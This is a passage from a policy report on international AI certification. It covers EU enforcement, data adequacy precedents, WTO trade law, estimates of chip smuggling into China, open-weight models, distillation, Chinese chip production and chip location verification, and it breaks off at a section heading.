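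The Commission has taken no further public action. In mid-October it was still collecting evidence and had announced no breach or penalty, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 被欧盟调查，若认定违反 AI 法案最高罚全球 3% 营业额*. In late November, Uuk described a letter that still asked EU leaders for evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market.

Four months is a short time for an investigation of this kind, and the Commission had said it would start with informal dialogue. It also has few staff for this work. Christoph cites a report by Pour Demain, a policy group, which recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise these models.

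Politics may further slow import restrictions. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that after the EU said it would fine Google €890 million under a different law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Refusing all American AI because the United States has no licensing system would provoke a much stronger reaction than a fine on one company.

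### Adequacy decisions, which do judge countries

The EU already judges countries on how well they protect personal data. Its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, lets companies send Europeans' data freely to a foreign country if the European Commission has found that the country protects data adequately. The Commission examines the country's laws, its courts, the independence of its regulator, and what its security services may do with the data. It must review each adequacy decision at least every four years. These decisions concern data leaving the EU, but they also help foreign companies sell services in the EU, because most online services need their customers' data.

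The Commission has made three such decisions for the United States, and courts have struck down two of them:

| Arrangement | Adopted | What happened in court |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbour | July 2000 | The EU's Court of Justice struck it down in October 2015 (Schrems I) |
| Privacy Shield | July 2016 | The Court of Justice struck it down in July 2020 (Schrems II) |
| Data Privacy Framework | July 2023 | The EU's General Court upheld it in September 2025 (Latombe) |

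In 2013, shortly after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance, an Austrian law student named Max Schrems complained that Facebook was sending his data to the United States, where intelligence agencies could read it. In Schrems I, the EU's Court of Justice held that a country's protection must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, though it need not use the same means. The court also held that the Commission had not properly checked American law.

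Privacy Shield added an ombudsperson in the US State Department to handle complaints from Europeans. In Schrems II the court found that American law still allowed more surveillance than was strictly necessary, and that the ombudsperson could not give the intelligence agencies binding orders. President Biden responded in 2022 with an executive order that limited surveillance and created a review court for complaints. The Commission based its third decision on that order.

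Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, challenged the third decision and lost. The General Court accepted that the new review court was independent enough and that the limits on surveillance were adequate. But it judged the American system as it stood in July 2023, so it did not consider what happened in January 2025, when President Trump removed the Democratic members of the board that oversees privacy in intelligence work and left it without a quorum. Latombe has appealed to the Court of Justice.

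This history is encouraging for certification in one respect, because a student's complaint led to a powerful country losing its certificate against the wishes of the Commission and many large companies. By contrast, the Financial Action Task Force has never listed a G7 country. Independent courts explain the difference, and the proposal for an IAIO does not provide for any.

Losing the certificate did not stop the trade, though. Most companies went on sending data to the United States under standard contracts that the Commission had approved. In May 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for doing so and ordered it to stop. The Commission adopted its third decision two months later, before Meta had to comply. If an AI certification scheme allowed a similar alternative, losing certification would harm a country less, but governments would have less reason to stay certified.

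### Whether European rules spread

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. Companies may follow an EU rule everywhere because making one product costs less than making two. Other governments may then copy the rule, sometimes because their own exporters already follow it. If AI rules spread like this, an import restriction could change regulation abroad without an agreement between states.

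Data protection provides the best evidence that rules on market access can influence companies and governments abroad. Trager and colleagues note that Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft changed their privacy policies because of the GDPR, and that it influenced regulation in at least 120 countries. Some governments changed their rules to get an adequacy decision. Japan, for example, adopted extra protections for data from the EU before the Commission granted it one in 2019. But many of the 120 countries already had privacy laws or plans for them, so the number overstates the GDPR's effect. Companies also limited how far they applied the GDPR. In 2018 Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users outside Europe from its Irish company's terms to its American company's, which put them largely outside the regulation.

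The evidence for AI is weaker. In 2022, Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung predicted that parts of the EU's AI rules would spread through both companies and governments. Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) says the AI Act's influence abroad "has yet to materialize". This is slightly overstated, because South Korea's AI law has some similar features and most leading American developers have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Soares notes that Meta has not signed and X signed only the chapter on safety and security.

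Whether a company applies a European rule worldwide depends largely on how easily it can treat Europe separately. A developer that tests a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it in Europe has effectively tested it for everyone, so that kind of rule should spread. Rules about how a service behaves are easier to confine to Europe, because the company can switch a feature off for users there. A company can also choose not to offer a product in Europe. For example, the licences for several of Meta's models that handle images have excluded companies and individuals based in the EU.

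Governments have had less reason to copy the AI Act than the GDPR, because copying it does not give their companies easier access to the EU market. A country certificate would give them that reason. The Japanese case suggests that this could work with a government already willing to adopt similar rules, but it is poor evidence of how the United States or China would respond.

### What trade law allows

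The World Trade Organization (WTO) has 166 members, including the United States, the EU and China. Its agreements generally oblige members to treat similar products from all other members alike, to treat imports no worse than domestic products, and not to ban imports outright. A certification scheme would appear to conflict with these rules because it would treat identical programs differently depending on which country their developers live in.

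In an appendix, Trager and colleagues argue that exceptions in trade law would protect the scheme. They assume that trade law covers AI, though they accept that this is debatable. The general exceptions allow measures necessary to protect life or health, unless a government applies them in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably or disguises a restriction on trade. A separate agreement on technical barriers to trade lets governments set product rules for purposes such as safety, and favours rules based on international standards, which the IAIO could write.

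That last point depends on who can join the IAIO. In a 2012 ruling on a dispute between Mexico and the United States over "dolphin-safe" tuna labels, the WTO's Appellate Body held that an international standards body has to be open to all WTO members. An IAIO open only to invited countries would probably not qualify. The agreement on technical barriers also covers only goods, so it would not help justify a ban on hosted services.

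The word "necessary" brings in a four-part test. Trager and colleagues think the scheme would probably pass if it worked, given the dangers involved and the agreed standards behind it. How it would do depends on the kind of ban:

1. **How important is the aim?** Preventing AI-assisted attacks on the public is about as important as an aim can be.
2. **How much does the ban contribute to it?** A model ban keeps risky models off the market and gives foreign governments a reason to regulate. Refusing a suspension arm contributes very little.
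3. **How much does it restrict trade?** A ban on everything from one country is extremely restrictive.
4. **Could a less restrictive measure reasonably do the job?** The EU already has one, which is to judge each provider separately.

The two cases that Trager and colleagues cite for the test suggest that its fourth part is the most difficult for certification. South Korea had barred shops from selling both domestic and imported beef, so that nobody could pass off imported beef as Korean. It lost because it could have used inspections, record-keeping and fines, as it did against other fraud. An exporter in Norland could likewise ask why the EU refuses its model without testing it. The EU could reply that it cannot learn what happens inside a foreign company unless a competent regulator is watching. That is a serious argument, but the EU would have to explain why its own AI Act does not require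 such a regulator.

In the other case, Antigua challenged an American ban on online gambling. The Appellate Body accepted that the ban was necessary to protect public morals, but the United States still lost because it had not shown that the ban applied equally to American companies that took bets on horse races. A country that refused unlicensed foreign AI would therefore need to require the same licence for domestic AI.

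### Shrimp, turtles and certified countries

The closest precedent for a country certificate is a dispute over shrimp imports. Sea turtles drown in shrimp trawlers' nets unless the nets have a turtle excluder device, a grid and trapdoor that lets turtles escape. The United States required its own trawlers to use the device. A 1989 law banned imports of shrimp caught in ways that harm turtles, unless the US government certified that the exporting country protected turtles about as well as the United States did.

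India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained, and in 1998 the United States lost. The Appellate Body had no objection in principle to making imports depend on another country's policies, which it said many of the general exceptions involve. It also accepted that the law served a legitimate purpose. It objected to how the United States had applied the law:

- Countries had to adopt essentially the same programme as the United States, even if another would have protected turtles as well.
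- The United States refused shrimp from uncertified countries even when the boats had used the device.
- It had negotiated seriously with countries in the Americas but not with the four that complained.
- Countries around the Caribbean had three years to adapt, and the four had about four months.
- Countries had no formal chance to put their case, and the United States gave a rejected applicant no written reasons and no appeal.

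The United States kept the law but applied it differently. From 1999 it accepted any comparably effective programme, gave applicants a hearing and reasons, offered training, and admitted shrimp caught with the device in uncertified countries. It also tried to negotiate a turtle agreement in the Indian Ocean region. Malaysia complained again, and in 2001 the Appellate Body ruled for the United States, holding that it had to try in good faith to reach an agreement with Malaysia but did not have to conclude one.

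The ruling partly supports Trager and colleagues' claim. Certifying countries can be lawful, and the IAIO would have some of what the United States lacked in 1998, including an international standard and a willingness to accept different kinds of regulation. It would also need to provide written reasons, a hearing, an appeal and the same lead time for every country.

Admitting shrimp caught with the device is a concession that would be harder to copy for AI. The equivalent would be to admit AI from a company in an uncertified country if the company itself met the standard. That would make the scheme easier to defend, but it would also weaken the pressure on governments, because their best companies could export even if the country remained uncertified.

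The shrimp ban was also easier to defend legally. The United States relied on an exception for conserving natural resources, which requires only that a measure relate to that aim. A ban on AI would have to rely on the exception for protecting life and health, which requires that the measure be necessary. A ban on models from uncertified countries might well be upheld if it had fair procedures and exempted companies that comply, but a ban on every product made with uncertified AI probably would not.

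### The security exception

Governments can also rely on a security exception, which Trager and colleagues quote as allowing a WTO member to take "any action which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests. The United States has long argued that this wording leaves the decision entirely to the government concerned, but WTO panels, which hear disputes first, have rejected that view since 2019.

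The exception covers several kinds of action, including those taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". In the first ruling, in 2019, a panel held that it could check for itself whether an emergency existed. It ruled for Russia, which had limited the transit of Ukrainian goods, because relations between the two countries had plainly broken down after 2014. In 2020 another panel accepted that Saudi Arabia faced an emergency in its relations with Qatar. It still ruled partly against Saudi Arabia, because failing to prosecute a pirate broadcaster had no plausible connection with security.

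In December 2022, WTO panels ruled against US tariffs on steel and aluminium and a US rule that goods from Hong Kong be labelled as Chinese. The panels found that neither measure responded to an emergency serious enough to qualify for the security exception. The rulings suggest that the exception could cover a ban on AI from an enemy during a grave crisis. The exception fits certification badly, because certification would be permanent and would also exclude friendly countries with weak regulators.

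China's complaint over the chip controls, filed on 12 December 2022, three days after the steel rulings, could have tested the exception on AI hardware. China claimed that the controls discriminated against it, restricted exports unlawfully and broke rules on services, investment and intellectual property, as USTR's *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies* records. According to Kanth (2022), in *China initiates dispute at WTO over US sanctions in CHIPS Act*, China also accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security too far. A spokesman for the US trade office replied that the WTO "is not the appropriate forum" for such questions, as quoted in PC Gamer's *China petitions WTO as more countries promise semiconductor sanctions*.

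The complaint seems to have stopped at the first stage, talks between the two sides. In January 2026 USTR, the US trade office, still listed it as pending and recorded no panel. China may have seen little use in winning. It also has its own export controls, which it might one day want to defend on security grounds.

### A court without an appeal stage

A government that loses before a WTO panel can appeal, and the ruling does not become binding while the appeal is open. But the Appellate Body has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019, because the United States blocked the appointment of its members. A losing government can therefore block a ruling indefinitely by appealing it.

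The United States did this in 2026. On 30 January, a WTO panel ruled for China in its challenge to American clean-energy tax credits and rejected the US defence under the general exceptions (Zhou, *Talk the Talk and Walk the Walk*, 2026). USTR (2026) responded that WTO rules were "inadequate" to deal with excess capacity. The United States appealed on 24 February (South Centre, *The IRA Panel Ruling and the Crisis of WTO Reform*, 2026), and the WTO took adoption of the ruling off its agenda (SUFE Academic Newsletter, *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles*).

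The EU has less freedom to do this. It belongs to a group of WTO members that have agreed to settle appeals among themselves by arbitration, as *Appeals after the Appellate Body* explains. China and Japan are also members, but the United States is not. China could therefore obtain a binding decision if the EU refused its AI because China was uncertified. If the EU refused American AI, either side could block a panel's ruling by appealing it, and the United States would probably respond with tariffs long before the panel finished.

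## Smuggled chips, open models and domestic substitutes

A country that other states refuse to supply can still get substantial access to frontier AI. Its companies can buy smuggled chips, rent computing power abroad, download a published model, train their own model on another model's answers, or use chips made at home. Most of the evidence on how well these methods work comes from China.

### How many chips reach China illegally

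The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023) predicted that smugglers could get thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year into China if they tried. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (CNAS, 2025) estimated that around 140,000 were smuggled in 2024, though the number could have been anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

The researchers used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with a random value for each unknown. They modelled small orders through shell companies and large orders through cloud companies acting as fronts. Where they could, they based the number of buyers and the size of orders on press reports. The simulation produced a range of possible totals, and confirmed cases account for only a small part of the estimated smuggling. If the middle figure is right, smuggled chips made up about 10%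 of the computing power for training that China acquired that year.

A larger estimate comes from the research institute Epoch AI, in *Diversion and resale* (2026), which worked from both ends of the trade:

1. It added up the chips that indictments and press investigations described as diverted or missing in 2024 and 2025. They came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents (the computing power of that many H100s). It then allowed for false or overstated allegations and for undetected smuggling, assuming that about a quarter of all diversion comes to light. This gave a median of 530,000.
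2. It estimated how many sellers of smuggled chips operate in China and how much each one sells. This gave a median of 700,000.
3. It combined the two, giving more weight to the first, and got 660,000, or about a third of China's total computing power.

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, had extended the CNAS figure through 2025 and reached a lower total.

| Estimate | Period | Middle figure | 90% range |
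|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

These estimates are not independent, since both later ones borrowed from CNAS's model. Nobody knows what share of smuggling is discovered, and Epoch AI allows for anything from 10% to 80%. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for almost nine-tenths of the alleged diversion in the first step of Epoch AI's estimate, and neither had been proven in court when Epoch AI published it. It is safe to conclude that smugglers moved hundreds of thousands of chips, but the figure of 660,000 is uncertain.

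Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that, according to licensing records, the US Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026. That is almost twice Epoch AI's middle estimate of the number smuggled. None of the approved chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since stopped sending its H200 to China.

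### What prosecutors have shown

American prosecutors have charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. In the largest case, prosecutors accuse several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia-based servers to a front company that passed them on to China. The indictment specifically alleges that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025, according to Epoch AI.

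In another case, the owner of a Houston company pleaded guilty and the authorities detained two other men over at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips (Savov, *US detains two for allegedly smuggling $160 mn Nvidia AI chips*, December 2025). Based on the plea agreement, Epoch AI counts 1,776 H100s as having reached China. That is a tiny fraction of any of the estimates, so the courts have confirmed little of the trade.

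Singapore has used fraud law. In July 2026, its police said that three companies in the Aperia group would be charged with lying to Dell, Supermicro and Asus about who would use their servers (Mohan, 2026, *Chinese Firm Founded by Alice Huang Acquired Smuggled Nvidia Chips*). Under a fraud charge, prosecutors have to prove that someone deceived the supplier, but not that the chips reached China.

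### Megaspeed: allegations and findings

Megaspeed is a Singaporean cloud company that became one of Nvidia's largest customers in Southeast Asia. Press reports cited by Epoch AI say it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, while Nvidia's survey of Megaspeed's sites listed about 86,000. The difference of about 50,000 is a large part of the case against the company, but the chips missing from the survey have not necessarily gone to China. Nvidia said in December 2025 that its review had found no diversion, according to UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*.

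Reuters later examined internal records of 110 contract approvals covering $13.3 billion of Nvidia hardware. Some of the largest deals were with Apex, a Singaporean subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The records do not show hardware reaching China or whether Chinese companies used it remotely, according to HeadTopics' *Megaspeed records show $13.3 billion in Nvidia AI chip contracts*.

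Bloomberg made the most direct allegation on 13 November 2026. It reported that a Chinese company founded by Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former head, had obtained smuggled Nvidia chips, and that a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed had used them. Mohan points out that the opening of the article does not explain how the chips reached China or whether Huang was involved.

Ten days later the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, Apex and five related companies to the Entity List, so they now need a licence for any item covered by American export rules and will normally be refused one. The department cited a "significant risk" of their "being or becoming involved" in diversion, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*. Officials can make that judgement without proving that anybody smuggled anything.

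Megaspeed says it obeys American export rules, and Alibaba calls the listing of Apex "erroneous", according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*. American and Singaporean investigations continue, but American authorities have announced no charges against Megaspeed.

The case also shows how slowly the system works. The Commerce Department began its inquiry in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but the listing came 17 months after that. Lawyers and officials then disagreed about what the listing covered. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, noted that it lacked the usual footnote extending a ban to foreign-made goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that its other rules already cover advanced AI chips wherever they are made, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade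 ban*.

### What the enforcers have to work with

When CNAS wrote in 2025, the Bureau had a budget of $191 million, of which about $55 million went to enforcement. CNAS estimated that smugglers had probably made $140 million in profit from just three reported deals. The White House had asked for $313 million for the Bureau, and Congress later gave it about $235 million for 2026.

The Bureau has few staff in the places where the chips go. In 2023 a single American export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Cooperation with local police can make up for some of this shortage, and Singaporean officers joined the Bureau's inspection of Megaspeed in June 2025. But in November 2026 Singapore's authorities said that they had "received limited information or assistance" from the Americans for Singapore's own inquiry, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore,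 US against chip smuggling*.

Customs data are a poor substitute for inspectors, because customs codes group AI servers with ordinary computers. C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, studied transactions from 2022 to 2025 and identified restricted chips worth $13.4 million on routes through Southeast Asia. It also linked one company, Megaspeed, to purchases of $4.6 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

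Malaysia requires a permit for American AI chips leaving the country but not for those arriving, so its government has no complete list of the chips that should still be there. Data centres also do not have to name their users. The Straits Times reports that people in the industry estimate about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market.

The planned disclosure law, due to reach Parliament in 2027, would fill only some of these gaps. It would cover only chips under American export controls, and the ministry was still collecting basic information about Chinese customers in late November, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). Some operators rent out only the building and its power supply, and may not know who uses the computers inside.

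The law would also make data centres report their electricity use, but those figures can't replace a count of the chips. Ten thousand H100s and their servers draw about 13 megawatts at full load. Removing 500 of them would cut that by 5%, and a week of lighter use could just as easily cause the same drop. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) notes that the minister did not say whether operators would have to report serial numbers or whether officials would inspect sites.

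The Malaysian government also has to decide what it is enforcing. On 12 November its trade minister said he did not see what law would justify investigating Megaspeed's local subsidiary if it had bought the chips for its own use, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Six days later Malaysia was investigating the company, but the minister said he had still received no evidence of illegal re-exports, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. After the American listing, Malaysia told data centres not to host or serve the seven companies, The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) reported.

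### Why nobody can recall a published model

An excluded country can get an open-weight model much more easily than a chip, and deleting the original file or changing its licence does not affect existing copies. In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers. Within about a week, someone had put them on a file-sharing network. Meta asked for links to be taken down, but this could not remove the copies people already had. Users can also retrain an open model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

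In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were about four months behind the best models overall. The lag is the time between the first model to reach a given capability level and the first open model to match it.

This sharply reduces the value of refusing to sell models. Suppose Norland, the invented country from earlier sections, loses its certificate for a year. At the end of that year, its companies could download models about as good as the frontier models of the eighth month, which would be better than anything they could have bought on the day the ban began. Norland would stay roughly four months behind the frontier however long the ban lasted. A chip ban would do more harm the longer it lasted, because the shortage would grow with every month of missed deliveries.

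A four-month lag can still matter, because if a new model is unusually good at finding software flaws, defenders in certified countries could use the time to repair their systems before an open equivalent appears. Benchmarks may also understate the lag, since developers can tune a model to do well on public tests and it may then perform less well in real work.

An open model also needs hardware. DeepSeek's R1, published in January 2025, has 671 billion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 671 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so loading one copy takes nine H100s. A company could get nine chips, but serving millions of users takes thousands.

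The lag could grow if developers stopped releasing open models. Many of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies, so a certification scheme without China could not stop their release. A scheme that included China could restrict releases, but China would then have access to the market and less need for open models.

### Training on another model's answers

A developer can also use a method called distillation, in which it sends many questions to a better model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The developer doesn't need access to the better model's weights.

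In DeepSeek's report on R1 (2025), a small model learned much more from a better model's work than from its own practice. DeepSeek's researchers used R1 to help prepare about 800,000 examples, many with the reasoning written out, and trained several smaller models on them. One of these, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6% of the problems in a difficult American mathematics competition. A model of the same size trained by trial and error, without R1's examples, solved 47%.

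An earlier experiment found less benefit from imitation. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human judges at first rated many of the models' answers as about as good as ChatGPT's, but further tests showed that the models had mostly copied its style and gained little factual accuracy. Both results make sense if distillation works best on skills for which the weaker model already has the necessary knowledge. DeepSeek also had R1's full reasoning to train on, whereas many companies now hide their models' reasoning from customers.

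Distillation therefore lets a developer catch up cheaply, but one that relies on it needs a capable model to start with and has to wait for somebody else to build a better one. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax) of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic did not show how much these exchanges had improved the developers' models. If certified countries stopped selling hosted AI to Norland, its developers could try the same thing through accounts elsewhere, and only the companies hosting the models would be able to notice.

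### Chinese chips

Huawei designs the leading Chinese AI chips, and SMIC, a manufacturer in Shanghai, makes most of them. Huawei's Ascend 910C performs about 800 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 12,800. That is 80% of the TPP of Nvidia's 2022 H100 and less than a quarter of that of the newer GB300. According to Huawei's published plans, its next chip, the Ascend 950, will perform 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, for a TPP of only 8,000. The TPP is lower because the 950 has one processor die, while the 910C has two.

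Huawei makes up for weaker chips by using more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend 910C chips and is faster than Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 system, but it uses about four times as much electricity, according to a 2025 analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis.

Huawei's output is harder to establish because the company does not publish it. In June 2025 the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026. That many 910Cs would have the computing power of about 485,000 H100s, which is less than Epoch AI's middle estimate for all the chips smuggled by the end of 2025. McGuire estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's total output for 2026 would have about 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's.

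Supporters of the controls argue that the controls slowed China down. SMIC cannot buy the extreme-ultraviolet machines that TSMC uses, and Chinese companies have struggled to make enough high-bandwidth memory. Some of Huawei's earlier chips depended on foreign factories, and CNAS notes that the United States was investigating TSMC for its part in making them. Chinese developers have preferred Nvidia chips when they could get them. CNAS counted 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025, and only two of them had been trained on Chinese chips.

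Critics, including Nvidia, reply that the controls gave Chinese chip makers a protected market. Companies that would have bought from Nvidia had to buy from Huawei, and their orders paid for better chips and software. The Chinese government has added to this demand. After the United States lifted its restrictions on Nvidia's weaker H20 chip in July 2025, China restricted imports of it, according to Epoch AI.

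Both effects are probably real, because the controls on chips increased demand for Chinese products while the controls on chip-making equipment limited their supply. It is hard to tell which has been larger. China had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal by 2015, so some of the growth would have happened anyway. Current figures fit the supporters' account better, but they don't show what would happen if Chinese companies learned to make good lithography machines.

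Few other countries could follow China's example. An excluded country without a chip industry would have to import from Huawei, which has had trouble meeting demand at home. So for now, the threat of losing access to chips is much stronger against Norland than against China.

### A chip registry

One proposed remedy is a register listing the serial number, owner and location of every advanced chip. Inspectors could use it to check whether the listed owner has the chip at the listed location. As a step towards this, CNAS recommends requiring companies to notify the Bureau whenever they export, re-export or transfer a controlled chip.

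They would not have to count them all. Suppose a data centre has registered 10,000 chips and 500 are missing. If inspectors choose 60 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips, the chance that they find at least one missing is:

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95

The register would mainly require paperwork from sellers and inspectors from governments. It would fail if nobody visited the sites, or if an operator had enough warning of a visit to borrow chips from elsewhere. It would also show whoever ran it where the world's AI data centres were, who owned them and how large they were. Many governments would not want the United States to have this information, and an international body might be more acceptable.

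CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes certifying the distributors who make the first sale and requiring approved carriers and digital shipping documents. These measures would make chips easier to trace on their way to the buyer, but would reveal little about what happened to them after they arrived.

### Checking where a chip is

A chip can help to prove its own location. A trusted server sends it a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures how long the exchange took. A signal in an optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets the reply after 5 milliseconds, the greatest possible distance is:

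200 × 5 ÷ 2 = 500 km

The chip could be in Malaysia but not in China, which is well over 1,000 km away. An operator can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but not closer, because the operator cannot make the signal travel faster.

In *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Burga argues that the most advanced chips can already do this, so it would cost little to introduce. He sees two ways to defeat it. An operator can disconnect the chip, which doesn't show where it has gone but alerts the authorities to look. Or someone with physical access can extract the chip's secret key and answer from elsewhere, which would be very hard to do for thousands of chips. A chip in a secure data centre with no outside connection would also fail the test, even if its owner had done nothing wrong.

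Nvidia has built a software version called Fleet Intelligence. On 30 November 2026 it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to install it. The system covers more than 100,000 chips so far, and Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for refusing, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia also has not given a timetable or explained exactly how it will check locations during audits, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

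Buyers may suspect that a chip able to report its location can do other things too. In July 2025, after American lawmakers proposed location tracking, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" in the H20. Nvidia denied there were any. Jacobs's *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* reports that Nvidia designed the software, Fleet Intelligence, without the ability to switch chips off, and that customers can inspect its code. This should reassure some customers, but it also means that Nvidia could detect a chip in a forbidden country and be unable to switch it off.

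### Easier exports for more secure chips

Burga would use export terms to encourage chip makers to build in such features. Under his plan, a company in a country with a high risk of diversion could buy only 200 H100-equivalents a year of ordinary chips without a licence, but up to 1,700 if the Bureau had certified the chips as secure. The chip maker would have to show through testing that its design resisted tampering. The plan amended the AI Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders, so it would now need a new legal basis. The Bureau could still attach similar terms to its current licences.

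Such a certificate would prove that a chip had certain features when it left the factory. Location checks could come first. Features that slow a chip down in a forbidden place, or shut it off unless someone renews its licence, might take years of research. Chip makers would pay for the testing and pass on some of the cost. If an attacker found a flaw in a certified design, every chip of that model could be affected. Buyers would have even more reason to distrust the chips because a foreign government could in principle disable equipment they had paid for. Burga himself does not think such features would make it safe to sell the chips to China.

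### The bills in Congress

By 4 December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to put three chip bills into the annual defence act, but Congress had not yet passed it, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*:

- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a location or inventory check on advanced chips sent abroad. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called such tracking untested and possibly infeasible, an argument that is harder to make now that Nvidia requires it of some customers.
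- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. A House committee had approved an earlier version by 42 votes to 2 in January, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).
- The Match Act would tighten controls on chip-making tools, after a period of negotiation with allies.

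A fourth bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would give whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their information. It has passed the Senate but still needs to pass the House, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. It may be the cheapest of the four because the fines would fund it. Employees may also know about false customers that no location check would reveal.

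### Location and safe use are different things

None of these measures would show what a chip is used for. The remote access rule of November 2026 adds a check on who the customers are but not on whether anyone tests their models.

Checking how chips are used would require evidence about the computation. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they are training. Inspectors would later take a sample of chips, ask the developer for the full training record, and repeat parts of the work to see whether the fingerprints matched. This could reveal a large training run that the developer had not declared. The method would need secure chips and a reliable register of them, and developers would have to let someone examine their most valuable secrets. No government has tried it on a frontier model.

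Even a perfect training record would only establish how the model was made. Testers have to examine the model itself to find out whether it helps users build weapons and whether its safeguards work, and a regulator then has to act on what they find.

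## Whether states would join, comply and enforce

A certification scheme relies on governments to punish one another by giving up trade, which they will do only if it seems worthwhile. The argument that exclusion would make countries regulate AI has five premises:

1. Access to certified countries' markets is worth more to a government than compliance costs it.
2. The main suppliers withhold that access together.
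3. A government that complies gets the access back.
4. The certificate reflects what a country's regulators and companies really do.
5. The countries that refuse trade can bear their own losses.

### Access must be worth more than compliance

A government that ignores the standard may not lose much. The certifier might not notice, and smugglers, open-weight models or other suppliers could replace part of what the country loses. If the government cares only about money, it will comply when:

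cost of complying < chance of detection × share of access truly lost × value of access

Suppose access is worth $10 billion a year to Norland, the IAIO has a 70% chance of detecting a breach, and exclusion would really cut off 60% of the access:

0.7 × 0.6 × $10 billion = $4.2 billion

These numbers are invented, but they show what the decision depends on. A regulator with several hundred staff might cost $100 million a year, far below the $4.2 billion limit. The larger cost comes from what the regulator forbids or delays, and a government that thinks its companies are about to take the lead in AI could put that cost above the limit.

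The main objection is that substitutes weaken the threat. If they cut the share of access truly lost to 20%, the limit falls by two-thirds:

0.7 × 0.2 × $10 billion = $1.4 billion

A standard that costs Norland $3 billion is worth meeting in the first case but not in the second. China may already be closer to the second. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200 chips they could buy under licence because they were trying to build their own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Threatening to withhold those chips would probably put little pressure on China to comply.

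The threat of exclusion would still be strong against countries that cannot make their own chips, such as Malaysia or the Gulf states. These countries have few frontier developers today, but a developer might move there to escape regulation elsewhere. Exclusion could therefore help prevent new havens even if it did not change China's policy.

### Suppliers must hold together

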